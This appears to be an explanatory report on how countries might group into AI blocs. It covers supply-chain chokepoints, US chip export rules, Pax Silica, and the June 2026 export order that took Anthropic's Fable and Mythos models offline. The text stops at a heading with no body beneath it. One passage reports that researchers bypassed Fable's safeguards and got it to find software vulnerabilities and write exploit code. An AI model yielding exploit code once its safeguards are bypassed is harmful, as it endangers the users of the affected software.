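# Regional AI blocs: how groups of countries might form around AI, and what that would mean for safety

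## What is an AI bloc, and why would countries form one?

An AI bloc is a group of countries that coordinate on AI inputs, systems or rules and withhold some benefit from non-members. The benefit can be a supply of chips, data-centre capacity, access to a powerful model or a vote on the rules. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) calls such groups techno-blocs and includes the arrangement under which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan limit what China can buy from their chip industries. Two newer organisations, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), come up constantly in this subject. Pax Silica is a US-led, non-binding initiative on AI supply chains that dates from December 2025. WAICO is an intergovernmental body that began in Shanghai in July 2026 at China's initiative. *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (Yurieva) counts 24 signatories of Pax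 Silica in June 2026 and 29 founding members of WAICO.

Withholding benefits from non-members is part of what defines a bloc. Countries that publish their safety research for anyone to read are cooperating, perhaps very usefully, but others can benefit without joining, so membership hardly matters.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips provide. An American firm such as Nvidia designs the chips, using software from a handful of companies. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the printed logic circuits to stacks of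 very fast memory. Cloud companies then install the finished chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. The whole supply chain depends on refined minerals.

A chokepoint is a layer controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers on a single scale. The table uses those figures, with newer ones for memory from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* and for foundries from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

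| Layer | Who leads | Share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Foundries, all grades of chip | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 50% | about 3,900 |
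| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 86% | – |
| Chip-design software | three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud platforms | three firms | 63% | 1,410 |
| Frontier models, by use | largest developer | 19% | about 1,150 |

The index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In memory, for example, SK Hynix has 50 percent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (after rounding), which gives 2,500 + 1,089 + 324, or about 3,900. Dividing 10,000 by that gives 2.6, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

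So the models, the layer people argue about most, are the least concentrated layer by firm, but they are much more concentrated by country. Akimitsu puts the concentration index near 500 for firms that produce frontier models and above 5,000 for the countries those firms come from. The country figure is so high because nearly all of the firms are American or Chinese.

ASML's hold on EUV machines looks very firm. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* puts the price of a standard machine at 200 million dollars and reports that ASML has sold almost its entire output through 2027. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's own history to reach a starting estimate of the late 2030s for when China will make such machines on a commercial scale. Heavy state support and the chance to learn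 from ASML's path could bring the date forward. China has since promoted a breakthrough, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judged in October that it had not closed the gap. Taiwan's hold on the most advanced chips is somewhat less secure. The often-repeated figure that the island makes 92 percent of them is several years old, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation to market before TSMC did.

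China's hold on minerals comes mostly from its refineries, and other countries could build their own. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing. It has about 1 percent of the cobalt ore but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Gallium has no mines of its own because refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Building this capacity would still take years, partly because no company wants to build a refinery to compete with an incumbent that can undercut it.

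Akimitsu also uses simple algebra to explain what membership of a bloc is worth. Let θ be an input's share of the cost of a product. If the input's price rises by 1 percent, the product's cost rises by θ percent. For gallium in a chip, θ is close to zero, so even a tenfold price rise would barely raise the chip's cost, but without gallium the chip can't be made at all. The danger at a chokepoint is therefore a cut-off, and a bloc can offer its members assured delivery rather than a discount. China, for example, put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. A shortage has a similar effect even when nobody intends harm, and it makes a place in the queue valuable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, with some customers reportedly offering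 to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Electricity is the only layer that no single supplier controls. Countries are limited instead by how fast they can add capacity. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, which is a large part of why Gulf states with cheap energy have bargaining power.

### What a bloc can share

Members of an AI bloc could share at least five things, and people who discuss "the" American or Chinese bloc often don't say which they mean. Members can share supplies, by guaranteeing one another minerals, machines and chips or by refusing them to the same outsiders. They can share compute, as when one country's data centres serve another country's researchers. They can jointly fund a model that all of them use. They can share regulation, so that a system approved in one country can be sold in the others. Or they can share only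 a forum, where officials meet to work out norms.

The things bloc members share differ greatly in how easily members can keep outsiders from benefiting. Supplies and compute are easy to deny because a chip can only be in one place at a time. A jointly built model is easy to deny until somebody publishes its trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with enough compute can run. Outsiders can copy regulation without permission. Members of a forum can withhold very little from outsiders apart from a vote.

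How solid a bloc is depends on three things: whether the agreement binds its members, whether outsiders lose something they would otherwise have, and whether members may join a rival. The European Union clearly meets only the first test, because its AI Act is binding law. Outsiders lose little, since a foreign company that follows the Act may sell in Europe, and member states make their own arrangements elsewhere. France is financing data centres jointly with an Emirati fund, and Germany is building a system for its public services with OpenAI. The chip restrictions on China are almost the opposite case. Each government imposes them under its own law and could lift them, but China loses a lot, and a partner that resumed sales would wreck the arrangement. Weymouth thinks overlapping membership is normal, with a country perhaps belonging to one group for compute and another for energy or regulation.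 If so, most real groupings will fall short on the third test, and calling them "blocs" will often overstate how solid they are.

### Sharing a cost

The simplest reason to form a bloc is to share the cost of AI, which is high and mostly fixed. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or fifty do. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used in a training run has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. The London institute Chatham House puts the big American cloud companies' spending on data centres and other infrastructure at more than 300 billion dollars in 2025 alone, which few national budgets can match.

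Suppose n countries equally split the fixed cost F of building a model. Each pays F/n, so a country joins if its benefit b is at least F/n. For example, suppose F is 60 and five countries have benefits of 45, 35, 25, 18 and 8 (all the numbers here are invented). No country would build the model alone, since even the one that benefits most would pay 60 to get 45. The first two could build it together for 30 each. Adding the third lowers the share to 20, and adding the fourth lowers it to 15, which is less than the fourth country's benefit of 18. The fifth would pay 12 for a benefit of 8, so it stays out.

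If outsiders can use the model anyway, the country with a benefit of 18 does better by leaving. It gains 3 as a member, but if it leaves, the other three continue the project and it gets the full 18 without contributing. So it leaves, and then the next one does too. The departures stop at two members, because each knows that the project would end without it.

| Country | Benefit | Net gain if only members can use the model | Net gain if anyone can |
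|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| D | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 131 | 63 | 71 |

The total gain is higher when the model is open, which is a real argument for openness. But A and B are paying for everybody, and their obvious remedy is to lock the others out until they contribute. That would turn the joint project into a bloc.

The benefits should measure how much better the joint model is than what the countries could get without it. If a free open-weight model already provides 70 percent of the value, the five benefits shrink to 13.5, 10.5, 7.5, 5.4 and 2.4. They add up to 39.3, which is less than the cost, so there is no case for building anything. This scenario is plausible, since Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many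 models. That is only one platform, but good free models make a joint one harder to justify.

In economics, a club good is something that members share and outsiders can't use. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) introduced the theory with the example of a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's dues and, past some point, makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the nuisance of the extra crowding. A club whose good never gets crowded has no best size, because more members are always better.

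Two countries can't use the same chip at the same time, so sharing compute favors small clubs. Sharing a trained model favors large ones, because its parameters can be copied freely, although running it still takes compute. The exception is a model that members value because their rivals lack it. Each new member then makes the model less valuable to the existing members, so the club stays small regardless of capacity. Buchanan also warned that the theory applies only to the extent that people join for economic reasons. It doesn't cover those who join for each other's company, which is a significant motive in alliances between countries.

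### Holding a chokepoint together

Cost-sharing would explain why countries form a cooperative bloc, but not why governments set out to deny chips or minerals to a particular target. The usual starting point for explaining this is Farrell and Newman's (2019) concept of weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

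Farrell and Newman argue that networks of finance, information and production grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so a few hubs soon carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, with no thought of foreign policy. But if a government has a hub in its territory, and laws and agencies that can compel the companies running it, it can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect.

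Their two cases show the difference this makes. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, is based near Brussels and serves about 11,000 institutions. As long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. The United States could gather information from internet traffic without anyone's consent, because so much of it ran through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting a country off from the internet.

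When hubs lie in several countries, those governments may have to act together to control access, so chokepoints can lead to blocs. The chip industry fits this pattern closely. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Japanese firms among the main suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking. The United States needs partners to cut off advanced chips, whereas China can cut off gallium on its own. A coalition for denying supplies would therefore probably form first on the American side, while a Chinese-led group would probably offer its members something else.

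Farrell and Newman wrote against the older, more optimistic view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that interdependence runs both ways, that networks have many possible hubs, and that imbalances fade with time. The AI supply chain partly supports Keohane and Nye. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that American chip designers depend on Asian factories, the factories on foreign equipment, and the equipment makers on parts from many countries, so nobody in the chain is self-sufficient. A country that cuts off supplies to others can expect them to retaliate. That should make governments careful, but it also gives each of them a reason to seek allies who control the layers it lacks.

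### Are blocs about firms or about rivals?

Weymouth offers a different explanation, in which the original problem is the few companies that control the chips, the compute and the leading models, and decide who may use them and on what terms. For example, Nvidia's programming interface, CUDA, became the industry's de facto standard without a vote by any legislature. Weymouth calls these firms "digital warlords" because governments can contain them or buy them off but never fully control them.

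In this account, international institutions help little because their members designed them to discipline states. Trade rules separate goods from services, which makes little sense for a robot with a language model inside it, and tax rules depend on a physical presence that a digital company may not have. So governments first try to regain authority on their own, through measures such as export controls and bans on foreign platforms. They soon find that compute, talent, energy and capital are scattered around the world, and then form blocs with other governments and with the firms themselves. A techno-bloc differs from an ordinary alliance because it includes firms.

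Governments go about this differently depending on what they have. Weymouth describes the United States and China as mercantilist, each building up its own industry while keeping critical inputs from the other. China also tightly controls its technology companies at home and exports cloud services and surveillance systems; one study found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The Gulf states trade their resources for what they lack. The United Arab Emirates got access to Nvidia's chips by offering money and cheap energy and accepting American security standards. The European Union has few dominant AI firms but a very large market, so it requires every company that sells there, wherever it is based, to follow its rules.

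Blocs may instead simply follow rivalry between states. GIGA (2025), a German research institute for area studies, describes the chip restrictions this way: the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others are limiting what China can buy, and China is building its own industry in response. If Weymouth's motive were the main one, governments with the same troublesome companies should band together even when they dislike each other, and the companies should end up weaker. Neither has happened. Weymouth acknowledges in a footnote that many blocs form among states that already had geopolitical ties, and writes that blocs give firms new markets and reinforce their dominance. The United States also needs less foreign help against American firms than the theory suggests, since it can act against them under its own law, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic suggests.

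Rivalry doesn't explain Europe well, though, because fear of China can't account for EU rules that fall heavily on companies from the United States, the EU's main ally. Nor does it explain why Gulf states that offered capital and energy could get chips, even though their Chinese connections had worried Washington. The two explanations are also getting harder to separate. Chatham House finds that governments are increasingly anxious about relying on others for AI, and that the closeness between AI companies and their home governments and militaries adds to the worry. For a minister in a third country, the fear of being cut off by an American company and the fear of being cut off by Washington may well be the same fear. On the present evidence, rivalry better explains whom a bloc shuts out, while Weymouth's account better explains the terms on which everyone else gets in.

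Five groupings come up most often. An Indo-Pacific bloc would join the United States to the Asian economies that make its chips, and Pax Silica comes closest to this so far. A China-centred bloc would combine WAICO with Chinese infrastructure and open-weight models. A transatlantic bloc would join North American developers to the European market and its rules. A bloc of the Americas would connect US compute to the minerals of countries such as Brazil, which has about a quarter of the world's graphite and rare-earth reserves but produces very little of either. A middle-power bloc would exclude the United States and China and pool the resources of countries that have significant economic or technical strength but no leading frontier developer.

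## How much does access to chips and models decide who aligns with whom?

In October 2025 the usual estimate gave the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, printed almost the same split in February. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, which counted the large chip clusters it knew about in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a newer method, tracing chips through customs records and adding those that China makes itself. By this count, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries, including Germany, Japan and the Gulf states.

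The drop from 75 to 72 percent probably comes from the change of method, because the American share of new compute is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts that share at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but those chips were weaker.

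China's total computing power is very uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip). Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods and reached a higher total of about 2.8 million, but that includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This higher total would be about 16 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) gives for the whole world, if the dates roughly match.

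Because chips can be rented, the compute located in a country should be counted separately from the compute its own firms control. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the share located in the United States, but the two shares cover partly different chips, because these companies also run data centres abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that location doesn't determine who uses a system either. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to a Singaporean company and rent its chips to a Chinese developer, while American export law governs what the owner may do with them. The Malaysian government can inspect the building and cut its power, but it can't get replacement chips without American approval.

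### How access becomes leverage

Access gives one government leverage over another only if the buyer wants something it can't make or easily replace. The supplier's government also needs legal power over the sale. American export law provides this even for chips made in Taiwan, because they are made with American technology, and it continues to apply after the sale. The supplier must also lose little by refusing, as it does when other buyers are waiting. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May that chip production had become the binding constraint on new AI computing capacity, so a supplier that withholds a chip from one country can quickly sell it to another buyer. Finally, the buyer has to believe that if it meets the conditions, it will get the chips and continue to get them.

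That last requirement is easy to overlook, and some simple algebra shows how much it matters. Suppose access is worth V to a country and the best substitute is worth S. A country that was sure of keeping its access would accept conditions costing it up to V − S. Now suppose there is a probability p that the supplier cuts it off anyway, leaving it with the substitute and a switching cost of K. The most it will accept falls to:

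(1 − p)(V − S) − pK

Suppose a country values access to a supplier's chips or models at 100 and its best substitute at 70, and a cut-off would leave it 40 worse off than if it had used the substitute from the start (all invented numbers). If it trusted the supplier completely, it would accept conditions with a burden of up to 30. That limit would fall to 23 if it saw a 10 percent chance of a cut-off and to 12.5 if it saw a 25 percent chance. Above about 43 percent, it would accept no conditions at all. But if the substitute were worth only 20, the country would still accept a burden of up to 50 at a 25 percent chance of a cut-off. Models now look more like the first case, where the substitute is good, and chips more like the second.

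A cut-off can also take effect faster for models than for chips. Customers who use a model over the internet can lose access within hours. Chips already in a data centre keep running after export licences stop, so the buyer comes under pressure only when it needs to order more.

### From tiers to bargains

The Biden administration made the most systematic attempt to use this leverage. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners in the first tier, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, which could still buy without a licence. Most of the world fell into the second tier, where officials would normally approve sales up to a cap of roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country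 through 2027. They would normally refuse sales to the third tier, which included China and Russia.

The rule was also meant to control where companies put their chips. A firm from the United States or a favoured ally could get a general permit to build data centres abroad, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the first-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule also required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with a presumption of denial outside the first tier.

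These tiers cut across existing alliances. The first tier included only ten of the EU's 27 members. It excluded Poland, a NATO ally, as well as Israel, India and Singapore. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Gulf states therefore still needed permission but no longer faced a fixed cap, which left them a lot to bargain over.

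The United Arab Emirates had started making concessions for access before that. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it in April 2024. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large, bring its security rules closer to American ones and prevent chips from being diverted to third parties. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. One year's imports would be ten times what the cap would have allowed by 2027. Only a fifth of the chips would go to G42. The rest would go to American companies operating in the UAE, so those companies would control most of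 this compute even though it would be on Emirati soil.

G42 still had to wait until November 2025 for its own licence. The Commerce Department then allowed it and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The UAE is probably the clearest case of chip access moving a country towards one side, though it was already a security partner of the United States and gave up its Chinese equipment more readily than a closer partner of China would have.

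The American AI export programme is meant to turn such deals into a standard product. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries, and to support the chosen ones with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Selling the layers together extends American leverage from chips to the layers where buyers have more choice, because a ministry that needs the chips gets the American model with them. But the programme depends on having enough chips to export, and in the first half of 2026, with the American share of new compute at 78 percent, other countries were getting a smaller share of deliveries than before the programme began.

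### Chips already abroad

Companies in China couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but until recently they could apparently rent them elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this practice.

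Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies headquartered in China or some 20 other countries access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them. The rule also applies to chips that are already installed, so an operator that later starts serving such customers needs permission. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that existing providers have 90 days to get this permission and that the rule also covers compute used to train models for those customers.

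Five countries face a further requirement. Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American-headquartered companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which gives them an advantage over local operators. Singapore is on the list even though it signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch, so membership doesn't guarantee access to chips. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have been trying to stay on good terms with Washington, though the timing doesn't prove it.

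The rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The department now holds that its 2023 rules prohibited the practice all along. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A data-centre owner deciding whether to drop its Chinese customers has to guess how long the policy will last.

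### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Foreign governments learned in June 2026 that Washington could also cut off access to a model. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it to defend their software against attacks.

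On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. That covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

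Lutnick's letter gave no reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The administration thought Anthropic had been careless. According to SiliconANGLE, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable and that he had declined. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic considered the flaw too minor to justify a recall.

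The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department regularly uses such letters for chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

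Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation fits the order poorly. The regulation concerns a short list of countries that includes Russia and China, whereas the order applied to every foreigner. A more basic problem is that someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. But engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export of its source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

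Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. All the approved organisations were American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

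America's allies had little success in getting exceptions. Britain asked for one, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that EU officials then had to raise the matter with the White House, and that the EU's own cybersecurity agency was among those cut off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling compute with middle powers such as Canada and Australia. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026)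 collects similar complaints about depending on the United States from politicians from Britain to Finland.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes press reports that described the order as a "kill switch" Washington could use against foreigners. It sees the order as a safety intervention through the wrong instrument, which reached foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This account is convincing for the first two weeks, when American users lost the models too, but it explains less well why every organisation on the first approved list was American. An ally's planning also depends more on whether Washington can do this again than on why it did it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of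 partners, reportedly at the government's request, and describes talks at the G7 summit about a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Such a scheme would make model access a benefit of membership, which it wasn't under the June order, when Britain, Japan and South Korea lost access despite belonging to Pax Silica.

### Chinese models as a substitute

Customers could turn to Chinese models, whose use on OpenRouter more than doubled during June. In the last week of the month it reached 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 78 percent more than the total for American models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* links the surge partly to fear of further sudden cut-offs.

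The order can't have started the shift, though. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. A strong new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also came out in mid-June and spread unusually fast. Chinese models were much cheaper too, with a million output tokens costing $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $50 from Fable (Fortune, 2026). The order probably sped up a change that was happening mainly because of cost.

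In mid-July Chinese models accounted for a record 58 percent of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter. That share overstates how far business as a whole has moved to Chinese models, because OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and token counts don't measure spending. At GLM's price, selling twice as many tokens as Fable would bring in less than a fifth of Fable's revenue. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that only 6.1 percent of businesses that pay for AI paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

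How well the Chinese models can replace American ones depends on the job. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) compiles the main estimates. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. On the usual formula, that 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The gap is often quoted as 2.7 percent, which isn't very meaningful on such a scale. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the broader lead at about six and a half months. It calculates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about half.

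A six-month lag hardly matters for customer service or routine programming, but it may matter a lot in cyber defence. A joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, which were the reason governments wanted Mythos. Open-weight models have the advantage that nobody can withdraw them once they are released, but Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best ones.

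A country that switches to a Chinese model such as Kimi or GLM still needs chips to run it, and China has few to spare. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The US Commerce Department has also warned that using Huawei's AI chips, even outside China, risks violating American export rules. A government can therefore replace an American model with a Chinese one within weeks and still need US permission to expand its data centres.

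That permission has the most influence over countries that, like the UAE in 2025, have money and energy but make nothing the chip industry depends on. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are in a stronger position because, as the MIT Center for International Studies argues, American controls depend on their part of the supply chain.

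## Is there an Indo-Pacific AI bloc?

In an Indo-Pacific AI bloc, the United States and its partners around the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific would build a political arrangement on the existing chip trade. They would protect the supply chain together and decide who gets what it produces. Pax Silica is the main candidate, but most of its members are now outside the region, and joining has committed them to very little.

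### What the region supplies

Japan makes much of the material that chip factories use. According to *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers. South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes Australia as a provider of critical minerals and Singapore as the anchor of Southeast Asia's computing network.

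India makes few advanced chips. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, lists India's contributions as chip-design talent, some capacity to process minerals, and political weight. India is also a very large market that American companies could lose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, and expects American products to face competition from Indian ones too.

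The Indo-Pacific countries' weak point is mineral refining. According to International Energy Agency figures that The Standard cites, China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Australian ore has to be refined before a Japanese factory can use it. So the Indo-Pacific countries could withhold chips from China almost at once, but they would need years to replace the refined minerals they get from China.

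### From seven signatories to 26

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. The newsletter International Intrigue, in *Behold… Pax Silica!*, described it as an American attempt to bring key countries together and secure control of the whole supply chain. According to VOA (2026), the department described it more mildly, saying it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and wasn't trying to isolate any one country.

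| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Portugal | 24 |
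| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |
| October 2026 | Paraguay | 26 |

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration at an international AI summit in New Delhi, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). Most of the June signatories joined around a second summit in Washington. The European Commission also signed for the EU in June, but the table's totals include only countries.

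Published totals for Pax Silica differ mainly because they were made at different times or count different things. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives 25 signatories for August, and Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026) gives the State Department's figure of 26 for 23 October, when Paraguay's foreign minister signed. Both fit the table. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries in June "plus the European Union and Taiwan", though Taiwan hasn't signed. The much higher figure of 35 is for the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate document about expanding access to AI. Some accounts list Estonia as a signatory and others as an observer, but the State Department's total is correct only if Estonia isn't counted.

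The Netherlands causes the most confusion. Some lists date its membership from December 2025, when it took part in the talks, but Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it had not signed. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

### What signing commits a country to

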